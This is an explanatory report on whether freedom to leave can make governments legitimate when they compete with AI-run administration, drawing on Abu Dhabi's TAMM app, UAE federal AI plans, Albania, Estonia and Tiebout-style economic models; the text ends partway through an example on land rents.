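# Exit, consent and legitimacy when jurisdictions compete by offering AI-run administration

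## The argument that freedom to leave makes government legitimate

Governments have long competed for people and money with low taxes, safe streets and quick permits. Some now also advertise AI systems that handle residents' applications, renewals and fines with little work by officials. Some of these governments, and some developers who want to build private cities, give newcomers no vote but let them choose whether to come and whether to stay. Political philosophers disagree about whether that choice can give a government the right to rule. The answer also depends on economics and on how easily people can move in practice.

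Suppose a structural engineer from Chennai has two job offers. One is in Abu Dhabi, where a hereditary ruler governs and foreign residents do not vote. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a single app there, TAMM, already renews identity cards, books doctors and pays parking fines, sometimes before the resident asks. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) reports that the emirate is spending that sum on an "AI-native" government, and *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) describes plans to cut waits from days to minutes. The other offer is in an imaginary city where the permit office opens at nine, the clerks sometimes lose files, and the engineer could vote for the council after living there for five years.

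She picks Abu Dhabi. Suppose that three years later the system rejects her application to run a small consultancy from her apartment because of a rule she thinks is stupid. She can't vote anyone out. A colleague tells her that she knew what the place was like when she came and is free to leave. He also says that the emirate wants engineers, so the rule won't last if enough of them hate it.

The colleague has made two separate arguments. His claim that she accepted the rules by coming and staying is the consent argument. His remark about the emirate's need for engineers is the discipline argument, which holds that rulers who fear departures will treat residents well, whatever anyone has agreed to. People who defend this kind of government often conflate the two.

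### Exit, authority and consent

A jurisdiction is a territory together with the authority whose rules apply there, such as a country, a town or a zone with its own laws. Exit means leaving a jurisdiction, or moving one's business or assets out of it, in response to how its rulers govern. Voice means trying to change how they govern from within, by voting, complaint, protest or appeal. The pair of terms comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. The engineer exits in this sense if she moves her savings abroad because of a new levy, even though she stays in the same apartment, but not if she goes home because her mother is ill.

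Legitimacy has two common meanings. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority, which researchers can measure with a survey (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, start from a similar idea, "subjective legitimacy", when they ask how the use of AI in government fares under five theories of the social contract. Most political philosophers mean the right to rule itself, which is the sense that matters here. A long queue for visas shows that people accept a government's terms, but it doesn't show that the government has a right to rule them, since people will tolerate a lot if the pay is high enough.

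A government likewise has de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey its rules, and legitimate authority if it also has the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates weaker and stronger senses of that right. In the weakest sense, a government is justified in issuing and enforcing rules. Abu Dhabi would then be justified in fining the engineer for her consultancy, even though she might do no wrong by running it quietly. A stronger right includes the power to create duties, so she ought to close the business because the government told her to, even if she is correct that the rule is stupid. In the strongest sense, she also owes that duty to the government. Which sense a defender of exit has in mind matters, because it is easier to show that a fine is justified than to show that the person fined had a duty to obey.

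Consent is the traditional basis for the duty. People who consent bind themselves, much as they do when they make a promise. The philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes several forms of consent in *Consent* (1998), his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People give express consent by a signature, a spoken commitment or a direct act such as raising a hand. They give tacit consent through conduct, including silence, when the situation makes it clear that the conduct is a choice. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections to a date and nobody speaks, everyone has tacitly agreed to the date. John Locke held that people also consent tacitly by continuing to live somewhere, and David Hume disputed this.

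Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if someone asked them, or if they were fully rational. Simmons thinks most appeals to it aren't really appeals to consent, except in cases like the unconscious patient who would have agreed to treatment. Someone who tells the engineer that any sensible person would accept such an efficient government is praising the government, but the engineer still hasn't agreed to anything.

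In Simmons's account, even actual consent binds a person only if they know the important facts, intend to consent, are competent to do so and act voluntarily, and if what they agree to is acceptable. An agreement to become a slave fails the last condition, even if the person signed it freely.

### Three degrees of AI-run administration

In AI-run administration, AI systems handle or decide cases that officials used to handle, with or without human sign-off, so the term covers very different arrangements.

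In the mildest form of AI-run administration, AI advises and an official decides. In Abu Dhabi's pilot scheme for food imports, for example, AI assists with the regulatory checks and officials make the final decision on each application, according to the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026).

At the next degree, AI decides cases under rules that people wrote. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes the emirate's wider framework in terms closer to this, with AI checking routine cases against government rules and returning decisions tied to exact clauses. Whether AI is advising or deciding depends in practice on what the official does with the result. Officials are still deciding if they open the file and think about it, but probably not if they approve four hundred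 results in a morning.

Governments automated decisions well before the current generation of AI. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, observed that in some large public agencies, the officials who once used their own judgment on individual clients had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key people. Zouridis and co-authors later described tax departments and social security agencies as typical examples. Human judgment now came earlier, in the design of the system, from people the applicant never meets.

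In the most extensive use, AI helps set the rules themselves. It might draft the zoning code, propose the fee schedule, or adjust permit criteria as new data come in, while a committee approves the changes in batches.

The extent of AI's role affects what a newcomer agrees to. If AI only advises, she accepts the judgment of officials, as migrants always have. If it decides, she accepts a rulebook and the AI's application of it. If it also helps to set the rules, she accepts a process that will keep making new rules after she arrives.

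### The argument in two versions

The consent argument runs as follows.

1. A government has the right to rule people who have agreed to its rule.
2. People who know a jurisdiction's terms, and who could leave at a bearable cost, agree to those terms by staying.
3. The residents of this jurisdiction know its terms and could leave at a bearable cost.
4. So they have agreed to its rule.
5. So the government has the right to rule them.

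Some defenders replace the second step with a contract that newcomers sign on arrival, so nobody has to infer their agreement from their staying. Freedom to leave then has a smaller but still important role, which is to let people withdraw from an agreement they have come to regret.

The discipline argument has a different structure.

1. Rulers lose something they want when residents leave, such as fees, taxes, rents or skilled labor.
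2. Enough residents would leave if the rulers served them badly, because they can move and have somewhere better to go.
3. Rulers can see this coming and can change how they govern.
4. So rulers serve their residents well.
5. A government that reliably serves the people it rules has the right to rule them.
6. So the government has the right to rule.

The fourth step concludes only that residents get good government. The fifth, that this gives the government a right to rule, is a moral claim and needs its own defense. One candidate is the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority attributes to Hobbes and Hume, that a state's authority is generally legitimate if it secures enough peace and public benefit. Another is Joseph Raz's "service conception". As the encyclopedia explains it, a person normally has authority over other people if those people act better on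 the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by working things out for themselves. For example, a builder who follows a good safety code may build a safer house than one who starts from first principles. Raz's test concerns people's reasons rather than how satisfied residents are, so anyone who uses it still has to explain why rulers who fear losing residents would pass.

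The two versions also depend on different facts. The consent argument depends on what each resident knew and how hard it would be for her to leave. If ten people in a city of a million cannot leave, the argument fails for those ten but may hold for everyone else. The discipline argument requires that enough residents would leave, and that losing them would hurt the ruler's budget enough for the ruler to care. It does not require that any particular resident be able to leave.

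Residents can consent to a government without being protected by the threat of exit, and they can have that protection without having consented. In a city with a long waiting list, every resident might have read and signed the contract and be able to leave tomorrow with little difficulty. But if the city fills each empty apartment within the week at the same price, its managers lose nothing when someone goes. The residents have consented about as fully as anyone ever does, yet the threat of exit doesn't protect them.

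Suppose a third of a port town's residents are specialists whom any rival town would take, and whose departure would bankrupt the treasury. The rest cannot leave because they have debts, elderly parents, or passports that no other country will accept. The town cannot give the specialists good courts and clean water without giving them to everybody, so it governs everybody well. The residents who cannot leave benefit from the specialists' ability to do so, but they have not agreed to anything, so the consent argument does not apply to them.

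### Who makes the case

Supporters of competitive government tend to come from the libertarian and classical liberal traditions. Ellerman, a critic, thinks this follows from how classical liberals understand consent. In *The Charter Cities Debate and Democratic Theory*, he says they require consent above all, and people can consent to a constitution that hands their self-government to someone else. If people can also enter and leave freely, classical liberals, in his view, have no further need for elections. His example is the economist Paul Romer's proposal that poor countries let foreign governments run new cities through appointed administrators. The newsletter writer wyclif takes a similar view of Dubai and Singapore in *The global competition between exit- and voice-based legitimacy*, where the rulers' justification in practice is that people chose to live there, much as shoppers choose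 a product.

The German entrepreneur Titus Gebel takes the idea most literally in *Free Private Cities* (2023). A for-profit company, the "Operator", would run a city under an agreement with a host state and protect life, liberty and property for a fixed yearly fee instead of taxes. Every resident would sign a written contract that neither side could change alone. Residents could cancel at any time, but the company could cancel only for good cause, such as persistent non-payment. Outside arbitrators would settle disputes. The company would choose whom to admit, and nobody would have a legal claim to enter.

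Gebel uses both arguments. He says that the signature makes his contract a "real social contract", and that a company that abuses its power will lose its customers and eventually go bankrupt. An article on private cities from FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, puts more weight on discipline. According to the article, contracts and arbitration help residents, but competition and "the possibility of a speedy exit" are what ultimately keep the operator from becoming a dictator.

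Balaji Srinivasan, an American technology investor, relies much more on consent. The "network state" he proposes in The Network State's *On Network States* starts as an online community, buys scattered pieces of land and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition. Members join by signing a "social smart contract", an agreement in blockchain code. In return for admission, they give an administrator limited powers over their digital accounts and property. If a member misbehaves, the community can freeze her deposit and lock her out of its buildings. Srinivasan writes that "given the consent of the governed, any form of government is internally legitimate", and he contrasts a "51% democracy", where a majority outvotes the rest, with a "100% democracy", where everyone has moved in and can move out.

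He uses the Ford Motor Company as an analogy. Ford's employees signed an agreement and can quit, so he thinks the company can ethically organize itself however it likes. He concedes that this works only where people can opt out completely, and that they might want a say in how a company runs if it is as hard to avoid as Google.

Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University in California, treats consent as a matter of degree. His *Graduated Consent in Contract and Tort Law* (2010) ranks express consent above implied consent, and implied consent above hypothetical consent. *The Constitution as if Consent Mattered* (2013) applies this scale to governments. The nineteenth-century anarchist Lysander Spooner had argued that the US Constitution bound nobody because nobody had signed it. Bell replies that the Constitution can still have a better claim over a person than an institution with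 weaker evidence of that person's consent. It would follow that the same government can be more justified in ruling an immigrant who took an oath than in ruling a neighbor who was born there.

Bell compares a constitution to a standard form contract that a very powerful party offers to a weak one on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Courts usually read the vague terms of such contracts in favor of the weaker party, and he wants them to read constitutions the same way. He also wants three-member panels to decide disputes between citizen and state. Each side would pick one member, and those two would pick the third.

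Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, makes a more modest claim, which concerns political freedom. *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (Somin 2012) defines this as people's ability to choose the regime they live under. Somin's *How Judicial Review Can Help Empower People to Vote with Their Feet* puts a voter's chance of deciding a US presidential election at about one in sixty million, which leaves the voter little reason to study the issues. People choosing where to live decide the matter for themselves, so they have a reason to learn about their options. Somin calls this "foot voting", and he includes moves between countries, within a federal country and into private planned communities. One of his examples is the more than one million Black southerners who left for the North and West of the United States between 1880 and 1920. In 1917 the NAACP, the civil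 rights organization, described the migration north as the most effective protest against lynching and lawlessness in the South.

The case for foot voting does not depend on the discipline argument. Somin follows the economist Charles Tiebout in arguing that people gain from having a range of places to live even if no government makes a special effort to attract them. He would keep elections, and writes in *How Foot Voting Enhances Political Freedom* that democracy is still better than dictatorship or oligarchy. But he would limit what elected governments can do where that gives people more opportunity to vote with their feet.

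## What AI-run administration does today and how it is sold to newcomers

Gebel's contract cities and Srinivasan's network states are still mostly proposals. The most developed example of AI-run administration is in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Officials there tend to announce targets and report results in the same press release, so it takes some work to find out what a newcomer could use on arrival.

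### Abu Dhabi's services app

Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement runs the emirate's digital services. In January 2025 it began a three-year, $3.5 billion (AED 13 billion) strategy. By 2027, according to the department's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*, officials are to digitize and automate every government process, move all government computing onto cloud servers under the country's own control, and put more than 200 AI tools into service. In Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Abu Dhabi's race to build an AI-native government*, Wesam Lootah, a director general at the department, defines "AI-native" as redesigning government around "intelligence, anticipation and human outcomes", which would be hard to measure.

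Pereira (2026), in *AI-native state*, reports that by December 2026 more than 100 AI tools were in use across more than 40 government bodies, with about 200 more in preparation. Many of these tools make no decisions about people. In an interview with Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, Lootah's examples include a tool that shows doctors a patient's history and another that monitors more than 625 road cameras for hazards.

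Residents mostly use the system through TAMM, an app that replaced dozens of separate agency websites and offers about 1,200 public and private services. A resident can use the app to send a photo of a broken streetlight to the right department, and Stanciuc reports that the department cannot close the request until the resident confirms the repair. In October 2025, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) presented a new version of the app and promised a feature, "TAMM by You", that would let residents propose services and vote on them. That would give foreigners a little voice over the services, but not over the people who run them.

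The same release introduced AutoGov, which handles renewals, payments and bookings before a resident asks. When a license is about to expire, AutoGov checks whether the holder still qualifies and contacts the agencies involved. Lootah says it already handles trade licenses and disability cards. Residents choose whether to use it. Ruba Al Hassan, another official at the department, told Rashid that she had entered her preferences, given her consent and stopped thinking about her car registration.

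Some parts of the system are mandatory. Most licensed health facilities must join Malaffi, the emirate's exchange for medical records, and Rashid reports that they are allowed to share records through it without a patient's written consent. Patients can ask a provider to limit the sharing. It is unclear whether they can refuse AI analysis of their records while still letting their doctors use those records.

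Officials most often cite the share of work that the app finishes without staff. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) put it at 95 percent of requests in January. In October, Lootah told Yovchev that TAMM processed more than 17 million transactions a year and completed 96 percent of them "autonomously". That would leave staff with roughly 700,000 a year.

But a transaction completed without staff was not necessarily decided by AI. Any website can collect a parking fine without a clerk, and governments had such websites long before language models. In January the department counted 1.9 million cases completed through conversational AI, about a ninth of the yearly transactions Lootah gave in October, although the two counts may not cover the same things. None of these figures separates approvals from refusals, which the engineer from Chennai would want to know about. High totals could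 also consist largely of routine work, such as renewing unchanged licenses, which saves people a lot of time but requires no hard decisions.

Some of the other numbers are hard to reconcile. The January release says TAMM eliminates more than 36 million visits to government offices a year, which is about two for every transaction on the app. It also says a program to improve customer service cut visits to service centers by 400,000. Officials may be counting different things. The convenience is probably real, but the government advertising the service also produces the statistics about it.

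### One application in the food-import pilot

AutoGov mainly repeats decisions that someone has already made. Machine-Readable Government, a project that Abu Dhabi and OpenAI announced in November 2026, deals with new applications. Its first pilot is the food-import scheme in which AI advises and officials decide. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the pilot is already running at the emirate's Agriculture and Food Safety Authority.

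A real rule from the same authority illustrates the steps, though it may not be part of the pilot. The authority keeps a "Golden List" of food products that clear the border faster. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the criteria include five consecutive shipments that met the standards, an approved health certificate from the country of origin, and import requests filed in advance. Suppose a company wants to put its Ethiopian coffee beans on the list.

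1. Before anyone applies, staff turn the written rule into conditions that a computer can test. The product qualifies only if the number of consecutive compliant shipments is at least five, *and* an approved body issued the certificate, *and* the company filed its request before the goods arrived.
2. The company applies. The AI system finds the shipment records, the name of the certifying body and the dates, and tests each condition against them.
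3. The system returns a result for each condition, with the clause it comes from. Suppose the fourth shipment had labels without a packing date. The result would be that the application fails the first condition, with a reference to the clause and to that shipment.
4. An official reads the result and decides. She can refuse the application, or she can conclude that a missing date on a label shouldn't count against the beans.

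This helps the company, which learns exactly which clause it failed and can dispute that finding. A clerk who refuses an application may give a vague reason or none. A defender of automated government could fairly say that many democracies treat applicants worse.

Much of the judgment, though, goes into the first step. Even for a rule as specific as "five consecutive shipments", somebody has to decide whether a labeling fault makes a shipment non-compliant, and whether a consignment that arrives on two ships counts once or twice. As in the agencies that Bovens and Zouridis described, the company will never meet that person.

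The official in the fourth step may also have little time. At the conference Pereira covered, Saud Al Dhawyani, who manages the department's digital infrastructure, said that import clearance used to take days and now takes minutes, with the decision "still with the human". If the whole process takes ten minutes, the official has less than ten for the review, which is probably enough for a shipment of coffee beans.

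It might not be enough for a person's livelihood. CairoScene reports that the framework is not meant to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect someone's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. But the planned uses include construction permits and business and freelance licenses. The engineer's consultancy would need such a license, and a refusal would clearly affect what she is eligible to do. So either an official will have to consider her case properly, or the department reads its own limit narrowly. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) says in a strategy update that TAMM has "predictive decision processing for routine approvals and compliance checks", which sounds closer to deciding than to advising.

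The project also extends a little into rule-making. Once the rules share a common format, officials can look for conflicts between departments' rules and test a change before they introduce it. The food authority could, for example, rerun last year's applications with a threshold of three shipments and see how many more products would have qualified. People would still choose the threshold, but they would rely on the system to estimate what each choice would do.

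### The federal plan

The UAE's federal government, which is separate from Abu Dhabi's, has a broader plan, most of which has not yet been carried out. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that AI agents would transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as collecting documents from three agencies and then issuing a permit.

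In late November, the UAE Cabinet approved a strategy for using AI in government. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), the government intends to train 80,000 federal employees in AI and at least halve the time its operations take. The Cabinet also endorsed FedAI, a shared platform from which government bodies can obtain AI models and tools, and the crown prince of Dubai named its first 17 partners two days later. Mira, which the government calls a "concierge agent", is due to open to the public in March 2027. Such plans make the government depend on outside suppliers. OpenAI is already building a ChatGPT for the UAE government that fits local speech restrictions, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026).

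It will be hard to tell whether the plan has succeeded. Sectors, services and processes are different kinds of things, so it isn't obvious what half of them would be, and an agency could call a service "transformed" after adding a chatbot. Another target is to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90 percent. If officials get 80 percent of cases right today, accuracy cannot rise by 90 percent, though the number of errors could fall by that much. The target for time is better because anyone with records from before and after can check it.

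The National (2025) reported that the federal government would also make a "National Artificial Intelligence System" an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026, to supply technical analysis and support decisions. Ministers have always had advisers, and advisers have no vote, but one that comments on every proposal could influence many rules without anyone outside the Cabinet knowing which ones.

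On December 8, 2026, the government issued a decree-law that requires human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures, and forbids AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). The law covers federal entities, whereas TAMM and the food-import pilot belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. It is also in tension with the plan for agents, because if people must review everything the agents produce, the number of reviewers limits how much time the agents can save, unless the reviews become very quick.

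### The drift from assisting to deciding

Managers in democratic cities expect something similar. In *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?*, Jieutsa (2026) interviewed eleven city managers in Quebec about scenarios for AI in municipal government. Jieutsa describes a drift toward "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise the city's systems instead of running them.

The interviews covered only eleven people in one Canadian province, and scenarios show what managers expect, which may differ from what their cities end up doing. The interviews are useful mainly because these managers answer to elected councils, so if they see the same drift, monarchy is unlikely to be the cause. A simple explanation would apply anywhere and doesn't require anyone to decide that AI should take over. An official who checks an AI system's results and finds them correct two hundred times in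 a row has good reason to check the next one less carefully, and her manager has good reason to give her more results to check.

Outsiders could judge how far this has gone by how often officials overturn the system's results and how long they spend on each one. An official who overturns one result in twenty is evidently reading them, but one who has overturned none in a year may have an excellent system or may have stopped looking. Somebody would have to recheck a random sample of the cases to tell which. Abu Dhabi could publish such figures for the food-import pilot at little cost, and they would be more informative than the share of requests completed without staff.

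### Albania and Estonia

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a minister in charge of awarding state contracts to private companies. He promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents.

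The title suggests much more power than the system had. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal responsibility stayed with an elected politician. The government said that decisions on tenders would pass to Diella in stages, but it did not explain at the time how officials would oversee them. Diella's documented work is help-desk work, and there is no well-documented case of it deciding a tender in place of an official. On the scale from advising to rule-making, Albania's virtual minister ranks below Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot.

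Estonia makes smaller claims and has a longer record. Its residents can do almost all their business with the state online, including, since late 2024, applying for a divorce. Most of this depends on ordinary software and well-connected databases. The tax office, for instance, fills in much of a person's tax return from records the state already holds. In 2019, news reports spread widely that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, but the Ministry of Justice later denied that any such project existed.

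Estonia connected its agencies under elected governments that voters could and did remove, so efficient digital government doesn't require residents to give up their vote. This also counts against part of Stanciuc's explanation of Abu Dhabi's success, that only an absolute monarchy could rebuild a state in this way. A ruler's authority does help, and digital government may come faster where nobody has a vote. Al Hassan told Rashid that when she meets eight government groups, they agree on a shared goal before the talks start, and that "there is no more fighting".

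Since 2014 Estonia has offered part of this administration to people who live elsewhere. Its e-residency program gives foreigners a digital identity that lets them set up and run an Estonian company online. More than 100,000 people have signed up. E-residency does not give them citizenship or the right to live in Estonia. In this report's terms, an e-resident who moves her company from Italy to Estonia but still lives in Milan has exited Italy only with her business.

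No charter city or network state has a well-documented system in which AI decides residents' cases, although their founders can start without old agencies or files. Even the lockouts in Srinivasan's "social smart contract" need only ordinary software once an administrator has decided that a member misbehaved. For now, a person who wants to live under AI-run administration has to choose among existing states.

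### Whether anyone moves for it

Abu Dhabi's officials present their system partly as a reason to come. The department ended its January 2026 release by noting that the population had grown by 7.5 percent, to more than 4.1 million, and that the emirate would continue to attract "talent, families and innovators from around the world". Companies get a similar pitch. *How Abu Dhabi aims to halve the time* (Varghese, 2026) describes a plan to cut business setup time by 53 percent. But Lootah told Fast Company Middle East that the emirate was not racing other nations.

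Population growth is weak evidence for the pitch. The emirate's statistics office reported growth of 7.5 percent for 2024, which was before the AED 13 billion strategy began and well before AutoGov existed. People were already moving to a place with plenty of jobs, little street crime and no personal income tax, and most of them needed a job or an investment to stay.

Surveys of people who already live there don't settle the matter either. The department reports that 92.5 percent of TAMM's users are satisfied. Rashid cites a 2026 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 86 percent of people in the UAE trusted their government to "do the right thing", compared with 53 percent in 28 other countries. These results are some evidence of legitimacy in Weber's sense, as belief, but they don't show why anyone came, and they leave out people who disliked the place enough to leave.

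No study appears to separate the attraction of AI services from that of pay, tax and safety. Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could show people considering emigration many pairs of imaginary cities that differ in salary, tax, crime and the wait for a permit, and ask which city they would choose. With enough answers, they could estimate how much salary a typical person would give up to get a permit in ten minutes instead of ten days. A plausible guess is that the engineer would give up something, but much less than the difference between a salary in Chennai and one in Abu Dhabi.

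Estonia's e-residents are the closest evidence that people will choose a government for its administration. The evidence is mixed, because an Estonian company also has access to the European Union's market and pays no tax on profits it keeps in the business. The e-residents also moved only their companies. Better paperwork can be reason enough to move when it takes an afternoon and a modest fee, but it is much less likely to persuade someone who would have to take their children out of school.

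AI services could still matter to people choosing between similar places. An accountant with similar offers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi will pay no income tax in either, and might well pick the city with the better app. But that advantage may not last. The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026) reports that the emirate is offering its system to other governments. The imaginary city where the clerks lose files could buy the system, and the engineer could then have both fast permits and the vote there.

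If few people come for the AI services, the consent argument can still hold. Someone who takes a job for the salary also agrees to the rest of the contract, including the clauses that didn't interest her, as long as she knew what they were. The discipline argument is harder to defend. People who came for the salary will probably stay for it, even if the licensing system treats some of them unfairly, so a ruler who watches only the number of departures could run a bad system for years without noticing.

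## How competition for residents is meant to work, and the tests of it

Economists have described conditions under which a ruler could learn a lot from where people choose to live. Much of this work starts from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956), which introduced what economists now call the Tiebout model.

### Why people hide what they would pay

Tiebout was answering two other economists, Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson, who thought that no market could settle how much a government should spend on public goods. Samuelson defined a public good as something one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. National defense is the usual example. People can enjoy it without paying their share, so they have a reason to hide how much they want it.

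Suppose ten families live on a street that floods. A barrier would cost 50,000, and each family would pay up to 8,000 for it. The barrier is worth 80,000 to them in total, so the town should build it. The council asks each family what the barrier is worth to them and plans to divide the cost in proportion to the answers. If the others are honest, a family that answers 1,000 will save most of its share and still get the barrier, because the declared total is 73,000. But every family can work this out, and if they all answer 1,000, the total is only 10,000 and the council drops the plan.

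A council can't withhold flood protection from a single household that doesn't pay, as a baker can withhold bread, so residents can understate how much they want it to avoid paying. Elections help a little in showing what residents want, but Tiebout thought they worked badly, because politicians have to guess what a "typical voter" wants and then tax people according to their means.

Charles Tiebout accepted that Musgrave and Samuelson were right about national spending. Towns seemed different to him, because a household leaving the city can choose among many suburbs with different taxes and services. Someone who pays higher taxes to live near good schools reveals something about what the schools are worth to her. If she hid that preference to avoid the taxes, she would have to live in a town with worse schools.

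### What the model assumes

Tiebout made seven assumptions.

1. People can move freely, and they go to the community that suits them best.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and services.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Their income doesn't depend on where they live. Tiebout imagined that everyone lives on dividends.
5. One community's services neither help nor harm people in another.
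6. Each package of services has an optimal number of residents, at which the cost per resident is lowest. Something in fixed supply, such as a beach, stops the community from growing forever.
7. Communities below their optimal size try to attract people, those above it try to lose them, and those at the right size try to stay there.

The engineer from Chennai doesn't fit Tiebout's model well. She moved for a job, but the residents in his model have no jobs. She also needed a host country to let her in. Tiebout knew that his assumptions were extreme, and he joked that no sane alderman would admit that a city was too big. He also treated moving expenses as the price of registering what people want, and wrote that higher expenses make the result less efficient.

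Tiebout defended his model by pointing out that ordinary markets don't meet the textbook conditions either. Nechyba (2007), in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*, argues similarly that economists still learn from the theorem on when markets would be perfect, though nobody thinks they are. He thinks the better question about the Tiebout model is how much pressure mobile households exert in a given place, and that it makes little sense to ask whether the model is true.

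### Two towns and two kinds of household

A short formula captures the choice that each household makes. Household *i* picks the community *j* with the highest value of

*v<sub>i</sub>(j) − t<sub>j</sub>*

Here *v<sub>i</sub>(j)* is the monetary value of community *j*'s services to household *i*, and *t<sub>j</sub>* is the tax there. Economists call the difference the household's surplus.

Suppose one town has automated government offices that cost each household 1,000 a year in tax, and another has human-staffed offices that cost 3,000. A hundred households of commuters value the automated offices at 2,500 and the staffed ones at 3,200, because they slightly prefer talking to a person. A hundred households of retirees value the automated offices at 800, because they find the screens confusing, and the staffed ones at 4,000.

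| | Surplus with automated offices | Surplus with staffed offices |
|---|---|---|
| Each commuter household | 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500 | 3,200 − 3,000 = 200 |
| Each retiree household | 800 − 1,000 = −200 | 4,000 − 3,000 = 1,000 |

If everyone can move, the commuters go to the automated town and the retirees to the staffed one, for a total surplus of 250,000 a year (100 × 1,500 + 100 × 1,000). If a national government automated every office, the commuters would gain 150,000 and the retirees would lose 20,000, for a total of 130,000. If it staffed every office, the commuters would gain 20,000 and the retirees 100,000, for a total of 120,000. Sorting yields 120,000 a year more than the better national policy, and all of that gain goes to the retirees.

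The moves reveal preferences without a questionnaire, but they reveal less than honest answers would have. A retiree who chooses the staffed town shows that human staff are worth at least 2,000 more to her than the screens, since that is the difference in tax. Her choice doesn't show that they are worth 3,200 more. If there were more towns, with more combinations of service and price, her choice would narrow the range of possible values.

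Neither town improved in this example. The automated offices were just as confusing after the retirees left. Tiebout stated explicitly that the local governments in his model make no attempt to adapt to residents, and that the successful ones are those that the right number of people happen to choose. He assumed that each town kept its costs as low as possible, either because its managers were competent or because other towns competed with it.

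So the model in its original form supports Somin's case for foot voting but not the discipline argument, which needs governments to improve.

### Services that get cheaper when more people share them

The example also conveniently assumes that each household adds the same amount to costs, 1,000 with automated offices or 3,000 with staffed ones, however many neighbors it has. That is realistic for a service like haircuts, but not for a flood barrier, which can protect an extra household at little extra cost.

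Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, wrote out a rigorous version of Tiebout's model and proved that it has an equilibrium, meaning an arrangement that no household wants to leave. He also proved that the equilibrium is efficient, in the sense that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. But the proof needed very special assumptions, which made the local public goods "essentially private". When he relaxed these assumptions in various ways, he could construct cases with no equilibrium or with an inefficient one. He concluded that Tiebout's idea does not lead to a satisfactory general theory.

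To illustrate the difficulty, suppose now that automated offices cost one of the two towns 100,000 a year and staffed offices cost the other 300,000, however many households use them, and that residents split the bill equally. If all two hundred households live in the automated town, each pays 500. The commuters have a surplus of 2,000 each and the retirees 300, for a total surplus of 230,000. If all of them lived in the staffed town, each would pay 1,500, and the total surplus would be 420,000. The retirees could compensate the commuters for their loss and still be better off.

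But no retiree will move to the staffed town alone, because the first household to arrive would owe the whole 300,000. So although everyone can move at no cost, nobody does, and the households miss out on 190,000 a year. They could also get stuck in the sorted arrangement, with a total of 250,000, so free movement doesn't ensure that they end up in the best of the three arrangements.

Stiglitz (1982), in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, likewise found that competition among communities is efficient only under "fairly restrictive" assumptions. In later models of clubs, whose members pay to share a facility such as a swimming pool, small clubs that compete for members tend to be efficient. But clubs, unlike jurisdictions, don't have to occupy a particular piece of land.

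Government software probably costs less per household in a large jurisdiction than in a small one, because a licensing system is expensive to build but adds little cost for each extra applicant. This is in tension with the assumption of many small communities, unless small places can buy the software from someone else, as Abu Dhabi hopes they will.

Property taxes cause another problem. Suppose a school place costs 10,000 a year and a town pays for schools with a property tax of 2 percent. A family in a house worth 800,000 pays 16,000, while a family in a small house worth 200,000 pays 4,000. The second family has a reason to come even if it would never pay the full 10,000 for the school. Calabrese, Epple and Romano modeled this kind of crowding and found that with property taxes, a single central government is frequently more efficient than many local ones. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Market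 for Local Public Goods*, defends Tiebout against the objection, arguing that a market-like process does work for many local public goods, including environmental ones.

### Land cannot leave

Even if people move freely and public services, like haircuts, cost the same for each additional person, a greedy ruler could still overcharge residents. They can take their labor and savings with them when they leave, but not their land. Friedman, in *Climate and Exploitative Taxation*, imagines a dictator whose neighboring territory provides the right level of public services for $10,000 a person and charges that amount. The dictator provides the same services at the same cost, charges $11,000 and keeps the difference.

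It seems that everyone should leave. To see why they don't, suppose that each resident rents one house.

1. Residents notice that they pay $1,000 a year more than people next door for the same services, and some of them move.
2. Their houses stay behind, and owners of empty houses cut the rent to find new tenants.
3. Once rents are $1,000 a year lower than next door, a tenant pays the same in total in either place, so nobody else has a reason to go.
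4. The dictator still collects the extra $1,000 from every resident. The landlords bear the cost, because they now receive less rent.

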